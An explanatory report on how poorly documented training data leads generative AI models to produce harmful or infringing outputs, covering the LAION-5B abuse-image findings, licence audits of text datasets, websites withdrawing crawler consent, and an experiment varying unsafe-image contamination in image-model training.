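# Harmful and infringing outputs from generative AI trained on poorly documented data

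## How generative models are trained and why the origin of their data is often unknown

Generative AI models are computer programs that produce text, images, sound or video on request. The organisation that trains a model, called the developer, gathers a very large collection of existing material, the training corpus, and adjusts the model until it can imitate the patterns in that material. Most of the material comes from the open web, often through several intermediaries, and the developer frequently cannot tell who made a given item, what terms apply to it, or what it contains. A record of these facts is called the item's provenance.

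It matters where training data came from because a model can reproduce it. The outputs at issue are sexual imagery of real people and of children, instructions for dangerous acts such as making weapons, abusive text, leaked personal data, and copies that infringe copyright. A model can also combine harmless material into a harmful output, so a harmful output does not by itself prove that the training data contained anything similar.

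### How text and image models learn

Both kinds of model are neural networks: mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, the weights. These start out random. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) explains the procedure for text with a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice* that begins "There are few people in England". Software first converts the sentence into tokens, numbers that stand for words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At each position the model gives a probability to every token that could come next, and training then shifts the weights slightly so that "people" becomes likelier after "There are few". A common measure of error is

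$$\text{loss} = -\log P(\text{correct next token} \mid \text{preceding tokens})$$

With natural logarithms, the loss is about 2.3 when the correct token has a probability of 0.1, about 0.7 when it has a probability of 0.5, and zero when it has a probability of 1.

Another book in the corpus may continue "There are few" with "sights", which shifts the weights in a different direction, and over very many examples the model learns which words generally follow which. When a famous phrase always appears in the same wording, no competing examples shift the weights away from it. Researchers cited by the Copyright Office tested Meta's Llama 3 on Noam Chomsky's nonsense sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". The model gave "green" a probability of 20% after "Colorless", and gave every later word more than 90%. Encoding a specific training item in the weights in this way is called memorisation.

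Many image models learn to remove noise from pictures, a method called diffusion. The developer adds random noise to a captioned picture and trains the model to predict that noise, so that software can subtract it. To generate a new picture, the trained model starts with pure noise and a caption, and the noise is removed step by step. Other image models turn pictures into tokens and predict them in order, much as text models do.

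Neither training objective has a term for who made an item, whether it is true, or whether its maker agreed to its use. A developer who wants to consider these factors has to keep that information outside the model and act on it at another stage.

### The stages, and what a developer controls at each

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts, divides AI development into six stages, from data collection to monitoring after release. The stages below differ slightly and are based on the points at which a developer can prevent a harmful output.

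| Stage | What happens | What the developer controls |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | The developer copies, buys or licenses material | Which sources to use and what to record about each |
| Filtering | Software drops unwanted items and cleans the rest | Which tests decide what stays |
| Pretraining | The model learns general patterns from the whole corpus | The mix of sources and how often each item recurs |
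| Fine-tuning | The model trains further on a smaller set of examples | Which examples shape its final behaviour |
| Refusal training | Fine-tuning teaches the model to decline certain requests | Which requests it should decline |
| Filters on requests and outputs | Separate software blocks some requests before they reach the model and some outputs before they reach the user | What to block, including after release |

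Mistakes get more expensive to undo as a model moves through the stages in the table. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of building a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. A developer who discovers a bad data source after pretraining therefore has a strong reason to rely on refusal training or an output filter instead of retraining from scratch.

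Filtering before pretraining avoids that problem, but someone has to define what is bad. GenLaw, a project on generative AI and law, notes that Facebook's moderation software once flagged the Declaration of Independence as hate speech. Researchers also disagree about whether to remove abusive text at all, since some think a model needs examples of abuse to recognise it and avoid producing it. Training the same large model with and without the text would test this directly, but hardly anyone can afford to do that. Small models are cheaper to test, but the results do not always carry over to large ones.

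The organisation at the bottom of the table often differs from the one at the top. A deployer uses someone else's model in its own product or work, as when a company builds a customer service chatbot on another firm's AI. The deployer can add filters and can sometimes fine-tune the model, but it did not choose the training data and depends on the developer for any account of it. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and fine-tune, give deployers more freedom, including to remove safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the downloaded copies.

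### Where the data comes from

Most training data comes from web crawls. Common Crawl, a public web archive, holds more than 250 billion pages collected over 17 years. According to the Copyright Office, scraped collections made up 82% of the weighted training mix for GPT-3, an early OpenAI text model. Developers can access such "publicly available" material, but they may not have permission to use it.

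Some developers have also used shadow libraries, websites that distribute copies of books or papers without the owners' permission. Books3, a set of 196,640 books from an unauthorised file-sharing source, became part of the Pile, a widely used text corpus. Licensed collections come from publishers, picture agencies and specialist data sellers. User data includes prompts and conversations from a company's own products. For example, OpenAI trains on ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out.

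Synthetic data is material that another model produced. Developers use it heavily in fine-tuning because it saves human labour, and researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger one. Licensed data at least comes with a contract and a seller who can be questioned, and crawled data comes with a web address. A synthetic example may come with the name of the model that generated it, but that model's own training data may be just as obscure.

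### Origin, rights and content

A developer may not know where a training item came from, what rights apply to it, or what it contains, and each gap can lead to a different harm.

When developers don't know where their data came from, planted or false material can get into it. In an October 2024 report, the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, described how easily this can happen. Publishers of image datasets often distribute lists of web addresses instead of the files themselves. When a domain expires, anyone can buy it and put new content at the old address before the next developer downloads it. This is called data poisoning, and it is hard to detect in a corpus too large for anyone to inspect.

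Not knowing who holds the rights to training data leads to infringement and breaches of privacy. A crawler records the site where it found an item, but that site may not have had permission to post it. GenLaw's examples include a Twitter user who posts an entire film in two-minute clips, and programmers who republish other people's code without its licence. Whoever labelled an item's licence may also have made a mistake. Private chats reach the web through leaks and hacks, or when one participant posts them without asking the other. GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, once generated a conversation between two real people, under their usernames, about an online harassment campaign.

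A dataset can contain unknown content even after software has examined every item. In 2022 LAION, a non-profit that publishes image datasets, released LAION-5B, an index of 5.85 billion links to captioned images, with an estimated probability that each image was "unsafe". In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the index included 1,008 links to known or likely child sexual abuse material. LAION (2024) then used hash matching, which compares files' digital fingerprints with those of known illegal files, and removed 2,236 links. LAION calls that number an upper bound on the links to material its partner organisations knew of, because many of the links were probably dead. Hash matching could not detect abuse images missing from the partners' lists.

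The vast majority of the matches had an unsafe score above 0.99, so the classifier had in effect flagged them. But tens of millions of other images scored above 0.95, and a general score for unsafe images could not distinguish the illegal ones. LAION used fingerprints that it had computed a year earlier for a different purpose, detecting planted images.

Closing one of these gaps does little to close the others. A developer can have a publisher's licence to copy a million files and still not know whether any of them explains how to make a poison.

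### The path of one photograph

The stock photographer Robert Kneschke licensed his pictures to an agency, which displayed them on its website. One picture became the subject of a lawsuit in Hamburg, so the early part of its history is documented. At that stage, the photographer can supply his name, the licence terms and the circumstances in which he took the picture. The agency's website also stated in plain English that automated downloading was prohibited.

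Common Crawl publishes a snapshot of the web about once a month. The research paper *LAION-5B* (2022) describes how LAION's software extracted image tags from Common Crawl's metadata files if they came with alt text, the short description a browser can show when a picture fails to load. The software did not keep text from elsewhere on the site, including any ban on reuse. The photographer's name and the licence were also lost unless somebody had written them into the alt text.

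LAION's software downloaded each picture, measured how well it matched its caption, and discarded about 90% of more than 50 billion candidates. *LAION-5B* (Beaumont, 2022), the announcement of the release, lists the columns in the resulting index: web address, caption, width, height, language, match score, and the estimated probabilities of a watermark and of unsafe content. There is no column for an author or a licence. LAION released the index under an open licence but added that the images "are under their copyright", a distinction a hurried user could easily miss.

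In April 2023, Kneschke found "heaps" of his photographs in a LAION collection and asked LAION to remove them, according to PetaPixel's *Court Rules Against Photographer Who Sued AI Dataset for Copyright Theft* (2024). LAION replied that it kept only links. He sued over the download and lost. The law blog Technology's Legal Edge (2025) reports that on appeal in December 2025, Hamburg's Higher Regional Court held that the agency's ban was not a valid opt-out because Kneschke had not shown that it was machine-readable in the second half of 2021. Hogan Lovells' case summary, *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V*, lists the case as pending before Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

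The lawsuit concerns only the index. The later steps are common for images in LAION-5B, but this photograph may not have gone through all of them. Someone filters the index, for instance to keep the images that a classifier rates as attractive, and downloads that subset with a tool that resizes each file. An exact fingerprint of the original no longer matches the resized copy. Some developers also train on computer-generated captions, and if those replace the alt text, the agency's own wording is lost too.

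Duplicate images also make the data harder to trace. LAION removed duplicates by web address, so the same picture on two sites counted as two items, each with its own caption. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025), which describes a later subset, cites an estimate of 700 million duplicate images in LAION-5B. If a photographer gets one address deleted, the same picture may still be in the index under others.

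The makers of Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model, told the Copyright Office that they had pretrained it on a filtered subset of two billion image and caption pairs. The finished weights contain no list of those pairs, so without the developer's records, an outsider cannot look up whether a given photograph was among them or what effect it had.

Other people download a model's weights, train them further on a few pictures of their own and publish the result under a new name. The description may name the original model but not the data used to train it. Correcting that dataset later does not change the models already trained on it or the copies made from them. LAION withdrew LAION-5B in December 2023 and released a cleaned version in August 2024, yet an older Stable Diffusion model based on LAION data stayed easy to obtain until the week of that release, when the company Runway took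 it down, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

A deployer offers the fine-tuned copy of the model to customers through a text box. If a customer's picture closely resembles one of Kneschke's, the customer cannot tell. The deployer can ask whoever fine-tuned the model, who can ask the original developer. The developer may have kept a list of web addresses, some of which no longer work.

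### Why nobody keeps better records

Developers most readily cite scale as the reason they don't know where their data came from, and scale is a real obstacle. A person who looked at one LAION-5B image per second, without sleep, would need about 185 years to see them all. By contrast, MNIST, a classic research dataset of handwritten digits, has 60,000 images, and researchers know which ones are mislabeled.

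Repackaging further obscures where data came from, because new datasets tend to be compilations of older ones. The Pile draws on 22 subsets, and anyone who trains on it relies on decisions other people made about each one. Routine cleaning can also remove the lines that identify an author. The Pile's creators deleted copyright information from abstracts of medical papers, and Meta stated in a 2025 court filing that it had removed such information from training data, along with other repetitive text, to improve performance. Synthetic data carries the problem into new models, since a developer who trains a model on another model's output may have no access to the data used to train the original.

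In other cases, developers may know where their data came from but withhold the information. The commercial developers the GAO interviewed disclosed little beyond general statements, such as that their data came from the public internet, and had not disclosed how much of it was under copyright. Developers' documentation also treats training data as proprietary. One expert told the GAO that transparency had worsened over time. Some of this secrecy protects genuine trade secrets, because a well-chosen corpus is a competitive advantage.

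Fear of lawsuits is harder to prove, because a company that stays silent to avoid them is unlikely to say so, but the incentive is clear. Kneschke could find his pictures because LAION had published its index. Getty Images sued Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, alleging that it had trained on LAION data and that its model produced distorted versions of Getty's watermark. A public list of sources lets potential claimants look for their work, and a developer can avoid this by publishing nothing.

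GenLaw accepts that nobody can inspect such corpora item by item, but argues that their size is a choice. Developers could train smaller models on data they can document, though those models would be somewhat less capable. It is unsettled how much capability they would have to lose. Researchers at Cornell trained an image model, CommonCanvas, on about 70 million images under Creative Commons licences, less than 3% of the number used to train Stable Diffusion 2, and reported comparable performance. Their result weakens the case that an image model needs billions of unexamined pictures, though a Creative Commons label on a reposted photograph is reliable only if the person who attached it had the right to license the image.

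## What audits of training datasets have found

In an audit, researchers try to establish where a training dataset's contents came from, what terms apply to them, or what they show. If the dataset is public, they can check its licence label and any statement that filters have removed illegal images. Few audits cover all of this, because reading licences and finding illegal images take different skills and tools.

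### How auditors work

An auditor traces a compiled dataset back through the older datasets in it, looking up the paper and code repository behind each one and reading the terms its creators set. This works only if the creators recorded this information. For *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023), volunteers went through about 500 papers to find the original sources of text datasets, but 7% of the datasets drew on web pages that their creators had not named.

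To find out what a dataset contains, auditors usually have to sample it. Random samples are good for measuring common things and poor for finding rare ones. If a fraction $p$ of the items is illegal, the chance that a random sample of $n$ items includes at least one is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

The 1,008 links to child sexual abuse material that David Thiel reported in LAION-5B are about one in every 5.8 million entries. A random sample of a million images would have only about a 16% chance of including at least one of them. An auditor who found none in that sample could rule out, with 95% confidence, only a total above roughly 17,500 in the whole dataset. People looking for rare material therefore search where they expect to find it, which gives them a minimum count.

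Classifiers avoid the sampling problem by scoring every item automatically, but even a small error rate produces many errors across billions of items. DataComp CommonPool, a set of 12.8 billion captioned images released in 2023 as a follow-up to LAION-5B, comes with software that blurs faces. In the curators' own test, the face detector found about 91% of faces. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, estimated that it had missed at least 100 million real faces. They also found credit card and passport numbers, and estimated that at least 136,000 images showed people's résumés, which a face detector is not built to catch.

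The curators had also run filters for sexual content. However, *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), an earlier audit of CommonPool, found that 1.03% of samples came from websites that the internet company Cloudflare labels "not safe for work". This check uses only the web address, so it also counts any harmless pictures on those sites.

Auditors use hash matching to find known illegal images. A cryptographic hash, such as MD5, identifies an exact file, so accidental false matches are very unlikely, but any change to the file, such as resizing, prevents a match. A perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, depends on how the picture looks and still matches after modest changes in resolution or colour. However, *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024) cites attacks that disguise a known illegal image from perceptual hashing, and others that make an unrelated image match. Users of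 a perceptual hash must also choose how close a match has to be, and a looser setting produces more false alarms.

Finding abuse images that are not on any list of known images requires a classifier trained to detect them and someone legally authorised to view what it flags. The child safety organisation Thorn has had such a classifier for years, and OpenAI (2026) published documentation for its own in November 2026.

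### Licences on 1,858 text datasets

Mahari and colleagues at the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of lawyers and machine learning researchers, audited 44 popular collections containing 1,858 text datasets used for fine-tuning. For each dataset, annotators gathered the licence information on GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code, three sites where researchers share or catalogue code and data. They looked for a licence that the creators had given to the data itself, not just to the accompanying code. They then classed each dataset as open to commercial use, non-commercial, academic-only or, if they found no licence, unspecified. If a dataset had several licences, they used the strictest one.

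The group's main figures are an omission rate above 70% and an error rate above 50%. An entry counted as omitted if the site showed no licence, whether or not the creators had chosen one. It counted as wrong if the site's category differed from the annotators' category, so a blank entry was also wrong if the annotators found a licence elsewhere.

| Site | No licence shown | Category differs from the annotators' | Category too permissive |
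|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 72% | 57% | 29% |
| Hugging Face | 69% | 65% | 27% |
| Papers with Code | 70% | 46% | 16% |

Most of the errors are omitted licences. On Hugging Face, 1,203 entries differed from the annotators' judgement, and 894 of those listed no licence where the annotators had found one. The "too permissive" column also includes some of these omissions, because the researchers treat a missing licence as more permissive than a non-commercial one.

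Permissive labels on restricted data were less common than blank licence fields, but more likely to mislead a careful developer, who would see no reason to check further. Of 432 datasets that the annotators classed as non-commercial or academic-only, Hugging Face listed 122 as open to commercial use. Often a contributor had mistaken the licence for the code for a licence for the data.

Some of these classifications are debatable. OpenAI's terms of use forbid customers to build competing models with its outputs, and the annotators counted that as a non-commercial licence. These terms were the second most common licence recorded in the audit, at 12.3%, but they may not bind a developer who got the outputs from somebody else. The annotators still could not find a licence for 31% of the datasets. For the rest, they recorded what the datasets' creators had declared, but could not establish whether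 the creators had the right to license text that other people wrote.

The gaps often begin with the datasets' creators, so the hosting sites are not solely to blame. *A Systematic Review of NeurIPS Dataset Management Practices* (Wu, Ajmani and colleagues, 2024) covers 238 papers that introduced datasets at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, between 2021 and 2023. Of these papers, 57% used data that others had already collected. Many of their authors wrote only that they had "collected" or "exported" it, so it is unclear whether they scraped a website or downloaded a prepared file.

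For 36 papers, the reviewers found no explicit licence in the paper, its supplements or the hosting site. The share of papers with a datasheet, a structured description of a dataset's contents and origins, rose from 48% in 2021 to 62% in 2022, then fell to 53% in 2023. These figures may be too low, because the reviewers looked for datasheets only in the submitted material. But these are peer-reviewed papers whose main contribution is a dataset, so documentation elsewhere is probably no better.

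One team put a licence on its videos from the platform Kuaishou, on the advice of the company's lawyers, but acknowledged that it could not license the clips it had taken from YouTube. Other teams applied a new licence to a whole compilation even though each source had its own terms.

### Websites that withdraw consent

Websites also set terms, which they can change after a crawler has visited. For *Consent in Crisis*, a later project of the Data Provenance Initiative, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) audited about 14,000 web domains used in C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three text corpora made from Common Crawl. They took the largest domains in each corpus and a random 10,000 of the ten million found in all three. They used the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, to collect monthly copies of each site's terms of service and its robots.txt, a file that lists which pages each crawler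 should avoid.

In mid-2023, about 1% of the tokens in the three corpora came from sites whose robots.txt fully barred at least one AI organisation's crawler. By April 2024, that share had risen to 5 to 7%. It rose from under 3% to between 20 and 33% for the largest domains, and from 3% to nearly 45% for large news sites. The jump came directly after OpenAI and Google introduced separate names for their AI crawlers, which allowed site owners to block them specifically.

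Counting tokens as restricted when they are closed to at least one AI developer gives a high figure, because restrictions vary by company. Among the largest sites in C4, 25.9% of tokens were closed to OpenAI, 9.8% to Google's AI crawler and 4.1% to Meta's. Site owners have to list each crawler by name, and many know only the famous ones. Some get the names wrong. For example, 4.5% of websites blocked two "Anthropic" crawlers that Anthropic does not recognise, but not the one it documents.

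Terms of service ruled out far more, around half of all tokens, though that estimate is imprecise (53% for RefinedWeb, plus or minus 30 points). Most crawlers ignore terms written in ordinary prose. Longpre and colleagues say robots.txt is not legally enforceable, although the appeal ruling on Kneschke's photographs depended on whether a ban was machine-readable.

These findings don't prove that anyone built these corpora against the websites' wishes. The pages in C4 date from April 2019, when hardly any site had an objection on file, though the researchers do not treat that earlier silence as consent. The audit does establish that a developer who trains on an old copy today is using some text whose publishers have since objected. Downloading the material again doesn't necessarily avoid this. According to Hong and colleagues, the tool that fetches CommonPool's images did not check sites'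 current robots.txt files, for reasons of practicality.

### Child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B

Before December 2023, people who worked with LAION-5B had noticed captions that suggested abuse images, but nobody had measured the problem. One reason was that private individuals may not legally search for such material and must report any they find, as Thiel explained in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*. Thiel began his investigation in September 2023 after an outside tip, but the sample that came with the tip produced no matches.

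Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, combined several methods so that each could make up for gaps in the others. He started with the images that LAION's classifier had rated most likely to be unsafe and submitted their web addresses to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service. PhotoDNA fetched the images and checked them for matches, so the Stanford team did not have to download or view any. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff may lawfully view such images, then confirmed or rejected matches.

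Next he used the confirmed matches to find more. Image models represent each picture as a list of numbers, and pictures with similar content have similar numbers. He searched for the pictures whose numbers were closest to those of the confirmed images, which gave hundreds of thousands of new candidates to check with PhotoDNA. Thorn's classifier picked out possible abuse images that were not on any list, and the highest-scoring ones also went to the Canadian centre. Finally, he compared exact fingerprints in the dataset with a list from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse for reports of such material.

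Thiel found 3,226 suspected images of child sexual abuse, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. The familiar figure of 1,008 counts only those that an outside organisation had validated. The images came from many kinds of site, including mainstream social media, according to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. About 30% of the addresses Thiel checked were already dead, so a developer who had downloaded the images a year earlier would probably have received more of them. His gut feeling was that the true number was two to five times what he had found.

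LAION disputes talk of "many thousands" because it removed only 2,236 links before the re-release. But it matched only exact fingerprints and web addresses, which would miss altered copies and images on no list. Its count also depended heavily on whose lists it used. The 2.2 million fingerprints from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation, produced 18 matches. The Canadian centre's 14 million produced 1,129, while just 3,114 from Thiel produced 1,714, with some overlap.

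LAION put the contamination rate, the share of items that a specified test labels unsafe, at about 0.00004%. In his report, Thiel is cautious about whether so few images noticeably changed what models could produce, which experiments would have to test.

Thiel had at first hoped simply to delete the links to abuse images, but anyone with an old copy of the dataset could then have compared it with the new one and obtained a directory of those images. LAION therefore removed some 65 million entries that had both a very high unsafe score and suspicious words in the caption, so almost all of the difference between the versions is other material. A stricter version leaves out about 176 million entries. People who hold old copies can use the difference to clean them, but LAION can only urge them to do so.

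### What has turned up since

Thiel had scanned only LAION-5B, and Fortune (2023) pointed out that other public datasets might contain similar images. In 2025 the Canadian centre found some in NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 images that researchers use to build nudity detectors. The centre's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reports nearly 680 images known or suspected to be abuse material or other harmful images of minors. More than 120 of them, or about one in every 5,800 images in the dataset, show identified or known victims. That is roughly a thousand times the rate that Thiel confirmed in LAION-5B, though the methods differ. The Canadian staff also reviewed images by eye, but they did not search for material that was new to them.

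NudeNet had been available for download since June 2019, and the centre found more than 250 academic works that cited it, used it or used a classifier trained on it. So abuse images were in the training data for the kind of software meant to keep explicit pictures out of other datasets.

Amazon found far more suspected child sexual abuse material when it scanned data it had gathered for training, and reported hundreds of thousands of items in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026). Amazon removed the items before training. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's story at length, adds that the AI-related reports NCMEC received rose from 67,000 in 2024 to more than a million in 2025, most of them from Amazon.

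Nobody has published how many of these reports concern real abuse images. Amazon compared its data with fingerprints of known material, but deliberately used a loose setting that its spokesperson said "yields a high percentage of false positives". It did not give the percentage. According to *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it could not separate the true matches from the false ones either, because the reports contained neither the files nor their fingerprints.

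NCMEC's figures on generative AI misled the public for half a year. Its reporting form had a single box marked "Generative AI", which was ticked on 485,000 reports in the first half of 2025. Newspapers and a Senate press release presented that total as a flood of AI-generated abuse images, but 380,000 of the reports came from Amazon and, according to the company, none of those concerned an AI-generated image.

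Missing provenance also did direct harm here, because without a source NCMEC cannot get an image taken down and the police cannot look for the abuser or the child. An NCMEC official called the reports "inactionable". Amazon replied that it does not have the necessary details because of how it sources data, and told Engadget (*Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*) that it had warned NCMEC of this in 2024. Other companies sent far fewer reports but said where the material came from, so providing the source is evidently possible, at least on a smaller scale.

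### Closed datasets

Outsiders can audit only public datasets, and the leading models are trained on closed ones. Thiel told Hendrix that his study was possible only because LAION had been open about its data, and that he suspected other generative models had the same problem to varying degrees. More is therefore publicly known about open datasets than closed ones, although lawsuits have revealed some facts about closed text corpora, such as the use of pirated books.

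Even a public dataset's use is hard to trace once developers have downloaded it. The DataComp datasets, which include CommonPool, had 2.2 million downloads by the time Hong and colleagues wrote their audit. The curators intended CommonPool for research, but its licence allows commercial use, and the auditors could not determine whether any popular commercial model had been trained on it.

The only evidence about closed datasets comes from the companies' own statements. Google and OpenAI told Bloomberg that they scan their training data and have reported suspected abuse images. Meta said that it scans but did not say whether it has found any. Anthropic also scans, and said it had not reported any such material from its training data. An outsider cannot tell whether its data is cleaner than Amazon's or its scanner requires a closer match.

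## Experiments that vary the training images of an image model

Audits show what a training corpus contains, but not how its contents affect a model. Comparing released models doesn't settle this, because they differ in architecture, captions and safeguards as well as in data. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *No Safe Dose* by training the same model several times on corpora that differed mainly in their share of unsafe images.

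### Seven corpora and 10,000 prompts

In the experiment, *N* is the number of images in a corpus, and *U* is the number that a classifier labels unsafe. The contamination rate is *p* = *U*/*N*. The unsafe output rate, *q*, is the share of a model's generated images that a classifier labels unsafe.

The team collected 7.94 million captioned pictures that other image models, FLUX and Midjourney, had generated. A classifier called LlavaGuard labelled 96,000 of them (1.2%) as unsafe, in nine categories that include nudity, violence, hate, weapons and disasters. None of these matches a legal definition of illegal content. The team then built seven corpora and trained one model on each:

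| Corpus | *N* | *U* | *p* | *q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe images removed | 7.85 million | 0 | 0% | 16.6% |
| Original collection | 7.94 million | 96,000 | 1.2% | 20.6% |
| Unsafe images duplicated | 8.24 million | 412,000 | 5% | 25.5% |
| Unsafe images duplicated more often | 8.64 million | 829,000 | 9.6% | 26.4% |
| Random subset | 1 million | 12,100 | 1.2% | 21.5% |
| Small random subset | 100,000 | 1,200 | 1.2% | 23.5% |
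| Subset with all the unsafe images | 1 million | 96,000 | 9.6% | 26.2% |

All seven models used the PRX architecture, with 1.2 billion weights, and the same training settings. Each generated 10,000 images from the same list of prompts. The list had 1,000 ordinary prompts and 9,000 adversarial ones (requests for unsafe images), with 1,000 for each category. Many of the prompts came from sites such as Civitai, where people share image models and pictures, so they resemble what some real users ask for. LlavaGuard rated the images, and three other classifiers rated them again: LlamaGuard 3, ShieldGemma 2 and the safety checker that comes with Stable Diffusion.

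### The effect of contamination

Across the four largest corpora, *q* rises with *p* at every step, but most of the rise comes early. Increasing contamination from 0 to 1.2% adds about 4 points to *q*, while increasing it from 5% to 9.6% adds less than one.

Some variation between models is due to chance, since training involves random choices such as the order of the images. To measure this, the team trained five models on the filtered corpus and five on the original one, and had each generate five sets of images. The averages were 17.7% and 21.8%, so the gap was again about 4 points. Results for the filtered corpus ranged widely, from 11.4% to 20.1%, but the highest of them was still below the lowest result for the original corpus, 20.6%. (The published grid of results probably contains a copying error, because its first row and first column hold the same five numbers for both corpora.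 Leaving out either one doesn't change this comparison.)

All four classifiers rated a larger share of images as unsafe when the model was trained on the original corpus instead of the filtered one, but their estimates varied. They rated between 9.2% and 19.3% of the filtered model's images as unsafe. Training on the original corpus raised the rate by 1.8 percentage points according to LlamaGuard and by about 4 according to LlavaGuard.

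Friedrich and colleagues summarise the levelling-off with a curve that pharmacologists use to relate a drug's dose to its effect. With both rates in per cent, it is

$$q(p) = 16.6 + 10.6\,\frac{p^{1.16}}{1.2^{1.16} + p^{1.16}}$$

According to this curve, contamination can never push *q* much above 27%, and half of its possible effect is present at *p* = 1.2%. The team infers that uncurated web data is already at this halfway point. The data give limited support for these conclusions. The curve has four adjustable numbers, and the seven corpora have only four different contamination rates, so a good fit is unsurprising. The 1.2% is also the rate in a collection of synthetic images, not in web data. The team reached the two highest rates by duplicating unsafe images, in equal numbers from each category, and a corpus with 829,000 different unsafe images might have produced a higher *q*.

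### Proportion or number

With the same 96,000 unsafe images in the training set, the unsafe output rate was 20.6% when the set had about 8 million images and 26.2% when it had 1 million. Shrinking the set from 7.94 million images to 1 million while keeping the proportion of unsafe images (*p*) at 1.2% made no statistically significant difference to the rate, although it removed seven-eighths of the unsafe images. At least within this range, the rate therefore depends on the proportion of unsafe images rather than their number.

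Each model trained for 100,000 steps on 256 images at a time, a total of 25.6 million image presentations. The expected number of unsafe presentations is therefore 25.6 million × *p*, whatever the size of the corpus. That is about 310,000 at *p* = 1.2% and about 2.5 million at 9.6%. For the same *p*, a smaller corpus contains fewer unsafe images, but each one is presented more often.

This leaves open whether the share of unsafe presentations matters or their total, since the two rise together when the length of training is fixed. To separate them, the team trained another model at *p* = 0.6% for twice as long, so that its total matched that of the original corpus, about 310,000. On the same 4,000 prompts, its unsafe output rate was 18.8%, against 20.0% for the original corpus. The rate had already been 18.4% halfway through training, so doubling the training time barely changed it. This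 suggests that the share matters, but the evidence is not decisive. The difference from the original corpus is only 1.2 points, each figure has a sampling error of about 0.6 points, and the team trained the 0.6% model only once.

The pattern does not hold at 100,000 images, where *p* = 1.2% gave 23.5%. Each image appeared about 256 times in that run, and Friedrich and colleagues suspect that the lack of variety made the whole model worse.

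A filter that catches a given fraction of unsafe images should therefore be about as useful to developers for 8 million images as for 1 million. The experiment cannot show whether a tiny number of child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B noticeably changed what models could produce, a question Thiel left open. The team could not legally use such images, and the lowest nonzero contamination rate it tested was about 15,000 times LAION's estimate of 0.00004%.

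### Ordinary prompts and the "17-fold amplification"

Contamination made no measurable difference to how often ordinary prompts produced unsafe images. The rate was between 0.5% and 1.5% for all seven models, and the model trained on the large corpus with 9.6% contamination had the lowest rate. With adversarial prompts, the rate rose from 18.3% for the filtered corpus to 22.8% for the original corpus and 29.2% at 9.6% contamination.

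Friedrich and colleagues conclude that contamination is "invisible to benign users". But 1,000 prompts yielded 5 to 15 unsafe images per model, too few to detect a small change. An increase of 0.1 percentage points would go unnoticed in this test but would add a million unsafe images for every billion a popular service generates.

The overall figures depend heavily on the mix of prompts, because

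$$q = 0.1\,q_{\text{ordinary}} + 0.9\,q_{\text{adversarial}}$$

If only one prompt in ten were adversarial, the models trained on the filtered and original corpora would both produce about 3% unsafe images.

The paper reports that 1.2% contamination leads to 20.6% unsafe outputs, "a 17-fold amplification". The division is correct but misleading. With no flagged images in the corpus, the model still produces 16.6% unsafe outputs, and the same calculation would give an infinite amplification. Contamination accounts for only about 4 of the 20.6 points, or a little over 3 points for each point of contamination. The ratio also compares the share of flagged images in the corpus with the share of unsafe outputs for prompts that mostly ask for unsafe pictures. For ordinary prompts, the model trained on the original corpus produced 0.9% unsafe images, less than the share in its training data.

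### Why filtered models still produce unsafe images

Filtering therefore leaves about four-fifths of the original model's unsafe output. Friedrich and colleagues attribute this largely to composition, a model's ability to combine concepts it learned separately. A filter may let through separate photographs of a kitchen knife, spilled red paint and a man asleep on the floor. A model that has learned all three can combine them when a user asks for a murder scene. The same ability lets it draw an astronaut on a horse, so a developer can't remove it without ruining the model.

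The evidence for composition is indirect, since the team mainly ruled out other explanations. One was that LlavaGuard had missed many unsafe images. To test this, the team trained a new model only on images that all four classifiers rated safe. This stricter filter removed another 14.7% of the pool, but the unsafe output rate fell only to 13.6%. Only 1.0% of the images LlavaGuard passed were flagged by at least two of the other three classifiers, so missed images are unlikely to account for most of the remaining unsafe outputs.

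To test whether synthetic images were to blame, the team trained a model on about 1.5 million real images from the web that LlavaGuard had filtered. The rate rose to 23.1%, which is higher than for the unfiltered synthetic collection. The 16.6% floor may therefore understate the problem for a developer who trains on real images.

The text encoder was a third suspect. An image model needs a separate network to turn the prompt into numbers, and that network has its own training data, which a filter on the images does not touch. The main experiment used an encoder called T5-Gemma. The team retrained the image model with CLIP, an older encoder, and with SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP that other researchers had adjusted to suppress unsafe concepts:

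| Text encoder | *q*, unsafe images removed | *q*, original collection |
|---|---|---|
| T5-Gemma | 16.6% | 20.6% |
| CLIP | 14.7% | 18.5% |
| SafeCLIP | 9.6% | 13.0% |

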